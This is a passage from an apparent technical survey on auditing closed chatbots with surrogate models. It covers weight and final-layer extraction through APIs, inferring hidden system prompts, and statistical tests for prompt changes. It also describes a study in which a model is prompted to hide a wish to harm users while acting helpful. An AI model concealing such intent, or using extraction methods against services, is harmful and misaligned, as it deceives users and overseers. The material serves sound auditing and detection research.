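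A fairly simple check is to train several copies on the same answers with different random seeds and compare them on the queries under study. Jagielski and colleagues point out that where the copies disagree, the answer depends on randomness in training and can't be attributed to the target. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the copies all started from the same open model and may share behavior inherited from it. Jagielski and colleagues also found that copies matched the target most easily on the most typical examples of each class, which is a drawback for audits of unusual behavior.

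### Solving for the weights

Some attacks avoid the randomness of training by calculating the target's weights. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) describes attacks on services run by BigML and Amazon, which returned a confidence score with each prediction. For a simple model such as logistic regression, those scores are enough. The model computes a probability *p* from *d* inputs using *d* weights and a constant:

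log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + *b*

Each query yields one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, where *d* is the number of inputs, so eleven well-chosen queries are enough to recover the whole formula of a model with ten inputs. The most obvious defense is to return less information, but attackers can still train a less accurate copy from the predicted labels alone.

Nobody can solve for a large language model this way, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one layer. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of *h* numbers by a matrix **W** to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The number *h*, called the model's *width*, is much smaller than the vocabulary. One version of Meta's LLaMA has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

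The lists of scores can therefore vary in only *h* independent directions, however many prompts an attacker sends. The attacker collects the scores for more than *h* random prompts, stacks them into a matrix, and counts the independent directions. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the count stopped growing at about 2,048, the model's true width. Factoring the same matrix gives **W** multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

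Commercial APIs didn't return all the scores, only log-probabilities for the likeliest few tokens. But they let developers add a bias *B* to the score of any token, and a large enough bias pushes that token into the visible list. Its original score *z*ᵢ, relative to that of a reference token *R*, is then

*z*ᵢ − *z*_R = log P(*i*) − *B* − log P(*R*)

The unknown constant cancels, as it does in log-odds. With five visible tokens, each query gives four new scores. The attacker continues until the list is complete.

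Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. As one defense, the researchers had suggested refusing requests that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities, since the attack is ten times cheaper with both.

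Extracting the final layer is of limited use to an auditor, because the earlier layers do most of the computation that turns a prompt into an answer. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extract those layers. The model's width might help an auditor rule out a suspected base model, but only if the API still offers the controls needed to measure it.

### Imitating chatbots

To copy a whole chatbot, an auditor has to train an open model on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that this improved open models' style, persona and ability to follow instructions, but did much less for their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers who rated the answers had trouble noticing the difference.

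This makes copies moderately useful for auditing a chatbot's tone or persona but poorly suited to auditing its medical errors. Auditors also shouldn't accept a copy just because its answers sound right. Part of the shortfall arose because the base model, LLaMA, was far weaker than ChatGPT. The same paper concludes that a group with an equally capable base model could easily mimic another model's persona and behavior, so copies made from stronger open models should be better surrogates.

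*Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) describes a test for *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. A developer who suspects a rival of distilling its closed model searches its API logs for questions the rival may have used, and gives them to an auditor with access to both models. The auditor then reports whether there is evidence of distillation, with a p-value. A positive result could also help an auditor looking for a surrogate, because an open model distilled from the target is a partial copy that someone else has already trained. But the open model's developer chose the training questions, which may not cover the behavior under audit.

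### Copies made for auditing

Before chatbots became common, auditors were copying closed formulas that score people, for example by how likely they are to commit a crime or default on a loan. In *Distill-and-Compare* (2017), Tan, Caruana and colleagues assume that the auditor can't query the formula and has only a set of records, each containing facts about a person, the score they received, and what happened afterward.

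The auditor trains two models on these records. A *mimic* model learns to predict the score, and an *outcome* model learns to predict what actually happened. Both have the same transparent form:

prediction = *h*₀ + Σ *h*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *h*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum gives the log-odds. Each input *x*ᵢ has its own curve *h*ᵢ, so the auditor can plot how the prediction changes with, say, age. If the mimic's curve is above the outcome model's at some age, the score may assign more risk to people of that age than their later behavior justifies.

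Tan and colleagues first tested their method on a published formula, a check that any surrogate audit could use. The formula scores the risk that someone stopped by New York police is carrying a weapon, giving 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for signs of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The mimic recovered these weights and gave the other inputs zero. They then copied a Chicago police score using 16 inputs, only eight of which the police said they had used. The other eight played no role in the mimic, though some of them were informative in the outcome model.

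COMPAS, a commercial score made by Northpointe, was harder to mimic. American courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Every kind of mimic that Tan and colleagues tried had a typical error of about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10. Training on 3,000 more people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98.

"Distill-and-Compare" considers whether its records may have lacked some of the facts that COMPAS uses. If a missing fact affects both the score and later crime, the model that mimics the score and the model that predicts later crime should tend to do badly on the same people. The correlation between their errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other scores, so missing inputs seem a likely reason for the mimic's errors on COMPAS. A copy of a chatbot could fail for the same reason if the target also reads search results or stored notes that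 the auditor's transcripts leave out.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known attempt to work out how COMPAS treats race is ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counts the score's errors for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

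ProPublica also fitted an equation that predicted the rating from race, sex, age, prior crimes, the current charge and whether the person later reoffended. With the other factors held fixed, black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high rating. For example, the equation gives an 18% chance of such a rating to a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior crimes who faces a felony charge and doesn't reoffend. For a black man who is otherwise the same, it gives 26%. In a similar equation for COMPAS's separate violent crime score, black defendants were 77% more likely to get a medium or high rating.

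In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) dispute what ProPublica inferred from these equations. Their main objection concerns age, which ProPublica divided into three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). To see how COMPAS uses age, they looked at the lowest scores at each age. The score of someone with no other risk factors should depend only on age, so these lowest scores should show how the formula's age term changes with age.

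Northpointe's guide describes that term as a straight line, but Rudin and colleagues found a line with several bends, steepest at the youngest ages. By their estimate, the age term of the violence score falls by 0.92 between ages 18 and 24 and by 1.09 between 25 and 45. ProPublica's lowest band therefore treats people as alike when their scores differ by almost as much as those of people twenty years apart. In the preprint of the article, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) note that black defendants in the data tended to be younger. An equation with crude age bands could therefore credit race with an effect of age. (The preprint also had a slip of its own: it said that ProPublica had assumed a straight line for age, which the published version corrected to three bands.)

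Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their estimate of the age term from the general score and tried to predict the remainder. The typical error of their best model was 0.506 with race among the inputs and 0.521 without it. A copy of COMPAS that doesn't use race can therefore be almost as accurate as one that does, so an accurate copy that uses race doesn't prove that COMPAS uses it. Rudin and colleagues hypothesize that the score depends on race only weakly, if at all, once age and criminal history are taken into account.

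ProPublica had earlier defended its equation against criticism from Northpointe. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* describes the equation as a test for a relationship between race and high scores among otherwise similar defendants. Such a relationship can exist even if race isn't in the formula. That is a fair distinction, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about age, because an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old differ in age, which seems to matter most to the score.

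The error counts are more reliable because they don't depend on the equation. When ProPublica counted only "high" ratings as errors, the gap widened, and black defendants who didn't reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to get such a rating. Rudin and colleagues object that a model based on age alone would look just as unfair by this measure. Their objection affects how to interpret the counts but doesn't change them.

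Their own reconstruction has large gaps too. They had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. They also had to assume that COMPAS adds up separate terms for each input, and they acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses. Northpointe replied that the equation in its guide was an informal description. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues take this as a sign that the company transforms age before using it, as they had conjectured. The company also revealed that it counts arrests, whereas they had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the pattern for criminal history became somewhat clearer.

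### The prompt and the weights in one copy

A surrogate trained on a chatbot's answers absorbs the effects of both the chatbot's system prompt and its training, so an auditor can't tell from the surrogate's weights which of the two caused a behavior. Suppose one company instructs a neutral model to raise a political subject, while another trains its model to do so and gives no instruction. If the two chatbots answer alike, copying either one will produce much the same surrogate, with the habit in its weights.

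An auditor can reduce the problem if the company also sells the model through an API. Answers collected through the API, under a system prompt the auditor wrote, should be shaped less by the consumer app's hidden instructions. A copy trained on those answers is better for testing a candidate prompt, although the API model itself would usually be a better surrogate than the copy. If the app is the only source of answers, a good copy may predict what the app will do next, but the auditor will need other evidence to decide whether the prompt or the training causes that behavior.

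## Replaying candidate prompts and judging the match

The auditor replays candidate prompts on the surrogate, then decides which one fits best. The second step is hard because matching methods that work well when both systems run the same model can fail badly when the models differ.

### Where candidate prompts come from

Some companies publish their prompts. xAI posts Grok's on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Anthropic includes prompts in its documentation. A published prompt is a strong candidate, but the auditor still has to check that it was in use when the target produced the answers. The version that matters most may also be unpublished. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) points out that xAI never released the altered prompt behind one well-known Grok incident.

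Other candidates come from leaks. Users sometimes post what they believe to be a chatbot's hidden instructions. The text may be genuine but outdated or incomplete, and a chatbot can also invent instructions it never had.

An auditor can also guess an instruction that would explain the chatbot's behavior. But almost any model will obey an instruction to bring up a subject, so a guess gains real support only if it also predicts something the auditor didn't write it to explain, such as which questions don't trigger the behavior.

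Finally, software can infer candidates from the target's answers. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) trained a small language model to read a system's replies to ordinary questions and write a prompt that could have produced them. The results were usually close in meaning to the real prompt but seldom identical, and they were less accurate when the replies came from a model not used in training. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested earlier methods on system prompts, and none recovered any prompt word for word. Their own method does better but requires access to the target's weights.

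An inferred prompt can suggest the topic and tone of the hidden prompt, but it is weak evidence of whether the operator ordered a behavior or merely allowed it. If the auditor tests the inferred prompt on the same transcripts used to infer it, it will fit partly because it was derived from them, so the test needs new answers.

The list of candidate prompts should always include three controls, which are no prompt, a generic prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", and a prompt about an unrelated topic. If the surrogate matches the target as well with no prompt as it does with the suspected one, the suspected prompt does not help explain the target's behavior.

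### Choosing the questions

The auditor should choose the questions before seeing the target's answers. Otherwise it is too easy to keep the questions that favor a preferred candidate. Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five open-ended questions for each topic. To look for a religious slant, for example, they asked what role religious leaders should play in a crisis instead of asking the model what it believed.

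In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how a company could tell that a rival had copied its system prompt. They found that questions with one standard answer are of little use, because a model gives nearly the same reply under any prompt. They therefore run two different prompts in advance, measure how similar the answers to each question are, and keep the questions whose answers differ most.

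The *AUC* is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. On 125 held-out general-knowledge questions, selection raised the AUC for recognizing a copied prompt from 0.878 to 0.980. An auditor can apply the same rule using only the surrogate, by running all the candidates on it and keeping the questions that distinguish them.

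An auditor selecting test questions should keep some on which the target behaves normally. Suppose the chatbot brings up politics when asked about cake but not when asked about bread. A candidate prompt that makes the surrogate bring up politics in both cases would match the target on cake but not on bread, and an auditor who asked only about cake would miss the difference.

The auditor then asks both systems the same questions, several times each because answers vary, and keeps tools and sampling settings as similar as possible. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, three answers to each of 25 questions were enough to recognize a copied prompt reliably. But that test ran both prompts on the same model, so it is a poor guide to how many answers are needed to compare two models.

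### Detecting a changed prompt in one model

Kröger and Barkett set out to detect whether a company has steered a chatbot toward an ideology. Their test compares two batches of answers collected at different times. They took the test from Levin and colleagues, who had designed it to detect stolen prompts.

The test begins by converting each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a separate program computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then averages the embeddings in each batch to get μ₁ and μ₂, and measures how closely the two averages point in the same direction:

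*s* = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (|μ₁| |μ₂|)

This quantity, the cosine similarity, is 1 when the directions are identical. To see how much difference chance alone would produce, the test shuffles the answers, as the MMD test does:

1. For each question, pool the answers from both batches.
2. Deal them at random into two new groups of the original size.
3. Recompute the averages and their similarity.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the shuffled similarity is as low as the observed one or lower.

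The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that give a similarity as low as the observed one, so 10 out of 1,000 gives a p-value of 0.01. If nothing has changed, the batch that an answer came from is an arbitrary label, and the observed similarity should look like a typical shuffled one. Kröger and Barkett reported a change whenever the p-value was below 0.05. Because the shuffling stays within each question, differences between questions can't produce a false result.

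They tried the test on three kinds of prompt change. In the first, they added a religious identity to a short neutral prompt. In the second, they told the model to sympathize with a conspiracy theory, such as Pizzagate or the claim that the Moon landing was a hoax, and to let this influence its answers without mentioning it. The questions in that experiment were about general topics like economic inequality and schools. In the third, they rewrote parts of Grok 4's published prompt to favor a conservative Christian worldview.

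| Change to the prompt | Model | Changes detected | Unchanged prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious identity | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious identity | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Rewritten Grok prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The conspiracy results are impressive because the questions were not about the theories. All 37 detections in the Grok result involve the same rewritten prompt, so they show only that the test reliably finds that one change.

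The test also picks up trivial changes. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt could trigger it, so someone still has to read the answers to see whether their politics changed. An auditor who ran the test weekly at the 5% level should also expect two or three false alarms a year on an unchanged system.

### Why the test fails across two models

In every row of the table, Kröger and Barkett compared a model with itself. They list comparison between models as future work. The distinction is easy to overlook, because a replay also compares two batches of answers and the same code would run without complaint. But the hypothesis under test is different. Kröger and Barkett's null hypothesis is

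P(*y* | *x*; θ, *s*, *e*) = P(*y* | *x*; θ, *s*′, *e*)

where *s* and *s*′ are the earlier and later prompts. The weights θ and the rest of the configuration *e* are the same on both sides, so a rejection points to the prompt. In a replay on a surrogate with other weights, the null hypothesis becomes

P(*y* | *x*; θ, *s*, *e*) = P(*y* | *x*; θ′, *s*ᵢ, *e*′)

Two different models will almost never have identical distributions of answers, even if the candidate *s*ᵢ is the target's exact prompt. *Forty Questions* (2026), for example, reports that models remain easy to identify from one-word answers after someone adds a system prompt. With enough answers, a test for identical distributions should therefore reject every candidate, including the true one, so a rejection doesn't indicate whether the candidate is the true prompt.

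A failure to reject doesn't confirm a candidate either. In that case, the procedure outputs "Insufficient evidence". The auditor may have collected too few answers, or asked questions on which the two prompts make little difference. The test also compares only average embeddings. If one chatbot argues for a policy half the time and against it half the time, while another is always neutral, their averages could be similar even though they behave differently. Worst of all, an auditor could get any candidate past the test by collecting fewer answers.

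### Comparing a candidate with a rival

A more useful question is whether the target's answers are closer to the surrogate's under one prompt than under another. Chen and colleagues' method asks something similar. For each question, it averages the embeddings of the answers from each source and computes

δ = cos(original, suspected copy) − cos(original, unrelated prompt)

where cos is the cosine similarity. The subtraction is necessary because any two sensible answers to a question resemble each other. A positive δ means that the suspected copy is closer to the original than an unrelated prompt is. In a replay, the target takes the place of the original and a candidate running on the surrogate takes the place of the suspected copy.

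Chen and colleagues tried this with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-plus on eight sets of questions. The copies were paraphrases of the original prompts. The average AUC was 0.876 when the original and the copy ran on the same model and 0.725 when they ran on different models, with averages for individual model pairs ranging from 0.619 to 0.863. So a prompt leaves a trace that carries over to other models, but the trace is weaker.

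A political audit would probably be harder. Chen and colleagues' unrelated prompts set a different task in the same field, such as checking drug interactions when the original was about diagnosis, but the candidate prompts in a replay may be several pages long and differ by one sentence.

Some of the failures were worse than guessing. In a task that asks whether a passage is positive or negative, the AUC was 0.239 when the original prompt ran on Claude and the copy on GPT, meaning that the unrelated prompt usually looked closer to the original than the copy did. More questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because the errors are consistently in the wrong prompt's favor. The researchers attribute this to the task's very short answers, which reveal little besides each model's formatting habits. They recommend answers of more than 50 tokens for comparisons between models.

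An incidental style instruction can also hide a correct match. Chen and colleagues put a request for a formal academic tone in front of the copied prompt. With both prompts running on Claude, the AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.547 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The same request made almost no difference on general-knowledge questions. If the target's prompt includes a line about tone that the auditor's candidate lacks, the candidate may look wrong even though its political content matches exactly.

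### Ranking candidates by likelihood

An auditor can also judge the match without collecting any answers from the surrogate. Instead, the auditor feeds the target's answers into the surrogate and computes how probable the surrogate finds them under each candidate:

score(*s*ᵢ) = Σⱼ log P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ; θ′, *s*ᵢ)

The auditor selects the candidate with the highest score. The method requires only text from the target, so it works even when the target's API returns no log-probabilities. But the auditor needs the surrogate's weights, or another way to get the probability the surrogate assigns to text it did not write.

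If the surrogate has the target's own weights, the method is well founded. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show this by splitting the average *loss* (the negative of the log-probability) into two parts. For answers that a model produced under the prompt *s*\*, the expected loss under any other prompt *s* is

E[−log P(*y* | *x*; θ, *s*)] = H + KL(P(*y* | *x*; θ, *s*\*) ‖ P(*y* | *x*; θ, *s*))

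H is the entropy of the model's answers under the true prompt, so it doesn't depend on the candidate. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The true prompt makes KL zero, so no other prompt can have a lower expected loss. Hu and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, every other prompt has a higher one.

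A prompt can leave a detectable trace even in sequences of numbers. Hu and colleagues told a small Qwen model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue number sequences. The average loss on these numbers was 0.410 under the true prompts and 0.516 under Qwen's default prompt. Their search method, which looks for a low-loss prompt without being given candidates, found one that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Both the loss comparison and the search required the weights of the model that wrote the numbers.

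### Scoring with another model

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) measured how much of this signal remains when a different model does the scoring. Amram gave Olmo 3 Instruct, a small open model, a system prompt describing a secret desire to harm the user. The prompt said there was currently no opportunity for harm, so the model should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after a cashier hands over too much change. Amram also collected the model's answers without the secret prompt, and filtered both sets to remove anything suspicious.

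The scoring used *base models*, which are models as they stand before post-training. A base model simply continues a document, so Amram wrote the start of one: a short header describing an AI assistant, followed by the user's question. One version of the header described an assistant that secretly wants to inflict harm, and another described an ordinary assistant. For a question *q* and answer *x*, the score is the log-likelihood ratio

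Λ(*x*) = log P(*x* | *h*_A(*q*)) − log P(*x* | *h*_B(*q*))

where *h*_A and *h*_B are the texts that begin with the two headers. A positive score means that the base model finds the answer more probable after the harmful description. A single answer is weak evidence, with an AUC of only 0.62, so Amram added up the scores of 30 answers to different questions:

Λ₃₀ = Λ(*x*₁) + Λ(*x*₂) + … + Λ(*x*₃₀)

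The table shows how well these sums separated the two sets of answers for each scoring model. The Instruct models were post-trained, so they received the actual system prompts instead of headers.

| Model that scored Olmo's answers | Text describing each possibility | AUC for 30 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct, which wrote them | Actual system prompts | 1.00 |
| Olmo 3 base model | Headers | 0.94 |
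| Qwen 2.5 base model | Headers | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | Actual system prompts | 0.61 |

The last row most resembles an ordinary replay. The auditor gives another company's chat model the correct system prompt and does little better than guessing. That company's base model did better with only a loose description. Amram suggests that base models from different companies are fairly alike because they learn from similar text, and that post-training makes them differ more. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The standard errors on the two Qwen figures are 0.07 and 0.08. In a harder test, which compared a secret wish to harm with a secret wish for friendship in Qwen's answers, Olmo's base model scored 0.68 and its Instruct model 0.66.

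Asking a chatbot which prompt had produced the answers worked worse than any of these. GPT-4.1 had an AUC of 0.48 and Olmo 3 Instruct 0.36, even though both were given the two system prompts.

The experiments used only models with about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and tested only hidden intentions that came from system prompts. Amram also supplied the hypotheses. Using 30 answers, the method picked the correct prompt out of six 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. That is useful for narrowing down a list, but it would be a weak basis for accusing a company.

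Amram had to leave a description of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant out of the list of six candidates, because the base model gave it the highest likelihood whichever chatbot had written the answers. A candidate can score highest simply because its wording suits the surrogate. A header about an unspecified hidden intention perfectly separated the answers of a model prompted to love owls from those of a model with no prompt, although the owl prompt contains no hidden intention. Amram concludes that such a header mostly detects whether there is a system prompt.

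The size of the score is also misleading. If it were a true log-likelihood ratio, a total of 10 would mean odds of about 22,000 to one, assuming the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand. Amram found that the scores should typically be multiplied by about 0.3, which reduces a score of 10 to about 3, or odds of 20 to one. In several comparisons the totals were also shifted in one direction, so even a positive total could favor the wrong possibility.

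Amram could correct both faults by prompting the audited model with each hypothesis and scoring its answers. Corrections fitted on a different model's answers failed. An auditor who has only the consumer app can't make the correction that works, and one with API access to the audited model could replay the candidate prompts on it instead.

### What the best score means when the weights are wrong

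Statisticians call a model *misspecified* if no setting of its adjustable parts reproduces the process that generated the data. In a replay, the adjustable part is the candidate prompt. A surrogate with the wrong weights is misspecified because there is usually no prompt, including the true one, that makes it answer exactly as the target does.

What happens to the likelihood score in that case is a standard result, which Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derives in a few lines. Write *T* for the target's distribution of answers and *P*ᵢ for the surrogate's distribution under candidate *i*. The expected score per answer is

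E[log *P*ᵢ(*y*)] = −H(*T*) − KL(*T* ‖ *P*ᵢ)

The entropy H(*T*) is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the highest expected score is the one with the smallest divergence from the target. When the weights are right and the rest of the configuration matches, the true prompt makes the divergence zero, and no candidate can have a higher expected score. If the weights are wrong, even the true prompt leaves some divergence, and a different prompt may leave less.

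Halbert White's "Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models" (Econometrica, 1982) sets out the general theory. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Akaike had already pointed out in the 1970s that the estimate settles on the point of least divergence. According to the Stanford notes, a misspecified model's parameter has no true value. A replay is riskier, because the target may well have a true prompt and the method can settle on a different one. Collecting more answers then makes the auditor more certain of the wrong prompt.

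A candidate prompt that differs from the hidden prompt can score highest because it compensates for a difference between the surrogate's weights and the target's. If the surrogate responds less strongly to hints than the target does, a blunt instruction to the surrogate may reproduce what a mild hint achieved in the target. The highest-scoring prompt then reflects both the hidden prompt and the difference between the models, and the score can't be used to separate the two.

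A related problem arises when the behavior didn't come from a prompt. Hu and colleagues also made models love an animal by altering their internal calculations, a technique called activation steering. Their search then recovered the animal much less reliably. In about a third of runs, it found a prompt that named the animal but selected a more generic one, apparently because that fitted the numbers better. A suspected instruction can therefore fit worse than a generic one even when the bias it describes is real.

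### An example with two candidate prompts

The choice of measure can decide which candidate prompt looks like the better match. Suppose that the political chatbot raised its subject in 2% of replies before an update and in 30% after it. The auditor suspects that the company changed the system prompt, and tests two candidates on the surrogate. Prompt A describes the subject as a legitimate topic of conversation, while prompt B instructs the model to look for chances to bring it up. The surrogate raises the subject in 1% of replies with neither prompt, 12% with prompt A and 28% with prompt B.

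The auditor would naturally compare changes in percentage points, but could also compare changes in log-odds. The target's log-odds rise by log(0.30/0.70) − log(0.02/0.98), or 3.04.

| System | Before | After | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2% | 30% | 28 | 3.04 |
| Surrogate with prompt A | 1% | 12% | 11 | 2.60 |
| Surrogate with prompt B | 1% | 28% | 27 | 3.65 |

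In percentage points, prompt B is almost a perfect match and prompt A is far off. In log-odds, prompt A is closer, with a gap of 0.44 compared with 0.61 for prompt B. Prompt A is also closer in ratio terms, since the behavior became 15 times as common in the target, 12 times under prompt A and 28 times under prompt B.

A likelihood score would side with prompt B, and emphatically. Suppose the auditor scores only whether each reply mentions the subject. If 30 of 100 replies from the target do, their log-likelihood is higher under prompt B by

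30 × log(0.28/0.12) + 70 × log(0.72/0.88) ≈ 11.4

This corresponds to odds of more than 80,000 to one. The calculation ignores the surrogate's lower starting point, and it would give the same result if the company had used prompt A.

These figures don't show which scale is right. Log-odds would be better if a prompt shifts the log-odds by about the same amount in both models, and percentage points would be better if a prompt tends to increase the frequency by the same amount regardless of a model's starting frequency. An auditor can only find out which is closer to the truth by measuring how prompts with known wording affect both models, and should choose the scale before seeing the target's results.

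The scale also affects how certain the auditor feels. With 1,000 replies in each condition, prompt A's shortfall of 17 percentage points is about nine times its standard error, which seems to rule it out. In log-odds, each candidate's gap from the target has a standard error of about 0.4, mostly because the surrogate without a prompt mentions the subject only about ten times in 1,000 replies. The auditor therefore can't use log-odds to tell the two prompts apart with the same data. The accusation against the company depends on which prompt it used, since prompt A merely permits the subject and prompt B orders the chatbot to promote it.

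## Whether behaviors carry over from one model to another

In the example of prompts A and B, a small difference between the two models could determine the outcome. Prompt A fits exactly if the target's log-odds respond to such instructions 17% more strongly than the surrogate's, while prompt B fits exactly if they respond 17% less strongly. An auditor therefore needs to know how closely two models' responses to the same prompt agree, which researchers have measured for several kinds of prompt. Behaviors that come from training raise the same problem, and the auditor also can't see the training data.

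### Persona effects

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a retiree in India or an entrepreneur who is comfortable with risk. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how much each trait changes a model's answers. They asked a question with two possible answers, changed one attribute of the persona, and recorded the change in log-odds:

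*d* = *z*(persona with value *v*₁) − *z*(persona with value *v*₂)

where *z* is the log-odds of answer A over answer B. They did this for 57 attributes in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model and a version of it after some post-training.

Post-training changes how strongly a model responds to personas. Zhou and colleagues describe this change with a multiplier *g*, which they call the *gain*. If an attribute shifted the base model's log-odds by *x*, they predict a shift of *gx* after training. The simplest version uses one gain for everything, while a more detailed version uses a separate gain for each combination of attribute and question type, because training doesn't affect all attributes equally. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effect for 157 of 171 such combinations but weakened the effect of gender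 on every type of question.

They then tested whether a pattern of gains learned from one pair of models helps to predict another pair. The borrowed prediction was

*ŷ* = β × *g*(source) × *x*(target)

where β is a single number, fitted to the target, that allows for a general difference in strength. This did worse than using one gain for everything in 40 of 42 transfers, significantly so in 29. A version with a second fitted number, which could ignore the borrowed pattern if it was no use, avoided the losses but gave no significant improvement in any direction. In OLMo-3, learning the gains from the model's own answers improved the prediction by 3.1% of the total squared size of the effects. Borrowed gains with one fitted number made it worse by 1.8% on average.

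These results are about how training *changes* persona effects, and an auditor can't use that method on a closed model without access to its base version. A second measurement is closer to a replay. When Zhou and colleagues predicted one model's persona effects directly from another's, the median *Q*² was 0.47, where

*Q*² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (squared size of the actual effects)

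A perfect prediction scores 1, and assuming that personas have no effect scores 0. The other model's responses therefore helped predict the effects but left more than half of their squared size unexplained. Scaling the target's own base model scored higher, at 0.62 to 0.79.

The study also shows why a high correlation doesn't prove that a surrogate is good. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompts given to a model, the old and new gains had a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99, but nearly all of that came from the average gain they shared. After the researchers subtracted the average, the correlation fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. In all six models they tested this way, gains relearned on the new wording predicted answers significantly better than the old gains with one adjustment for strength. So a candidate that paraphrases the real system prompt could produce a somewhat different pattern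 of behavior even on the right weights. Changing only the examples in the prompt did less harm, and the old pattern was still useful in four of the six models.

### System prompts tuned for another model

The appendix of "Surrogate Fidelity" has a more direct test of system prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. They ran it separately for each of 11 models on a difficult reading task, in which the model decides whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Then they gave each model's best prompt to the other ten models and recorded the results in an 11 × 11 matrix.

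Transferred prompts lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4% compared with the recipient's ordinary prompt. This average partly reflects how rarely they changed the recipients' answers, which stayed the same on 90.4% of items. A prompt could also help when transferred from one model to another but not in the reverse direction.

An auditor uses a replay to learn what a prompt changed, but a finer measurement suggests that a prompt's effect on one model poorly predicts its effect on another. Chlenski and colleagues gave all 11 models the same ten new system prompts and recorded how far each prompt moved the log-odds on each item. Across pairs of models, these shifts had a mean *r*² of 0.092, so one model's shifts accounted for about 9% of the variation in another's on average. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which come from the same company and agreed closely in their log-odds under these prompts (*r*²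 of 0.840), had an *r*² of only 0.095 for their shifts.

Missing data may make the agreement look worse than it is. Commercial APIs list only the most likely tokens, so on tasks of this kind the researchers had to fill in 13.5% to 51% of the scores from hosted models. When they filled in missing scores on another task, a similar measure of agreement between open and hosted models fell from 0.404 to 0.165. But missing data can't be the whole explanation, because the four Qwen models had no missing scores and the *r*² for their shifts was just 0.030, or 0.077 without the smallest model.

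Chlenski and colleagues also asked whether a prompt tuned on one model makes a second model behave more like the first. Across items, they correlated the original gap between the two models with the second model's shift under the new prompt. The correlation was 0.71 when the second model was Qwen 2.5-14B, which suggests that prompts can easily steer it toward other models, and about zero when it was GPT-4o. However, a prompt that only pulled extreme answers toward the middle would also produce a positive correlation, because both the gap and the shift are calculated by subtracting the second model's original log-odds.

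### Irrelevant prompts and plain instructions

Some prompts work for reasons that aren't clear from their wording. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts that improve a model's test scores without mentioning the task. They banned words such as "equation" and "calculate" from prompts for mathematics, and encouraged prompts about tone, ritual or persona. The resulting prompts often matched or beat standard prompting methods.

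The researchers then took prompts found on OLMo-3-7B, gave them to two smaller models, and concluded that they transfer poorly. On grade-school mathematics, for example, accuracy was 89.7% for OLMo and less than 40% for the others. But the smaller models are much worse at mathematics under any prompt. It is fairer to compare each model's score under OLMo's prompt with its score under a spurious prompt found for that model:

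| Task | Model | With its own prompt | With OLMo's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
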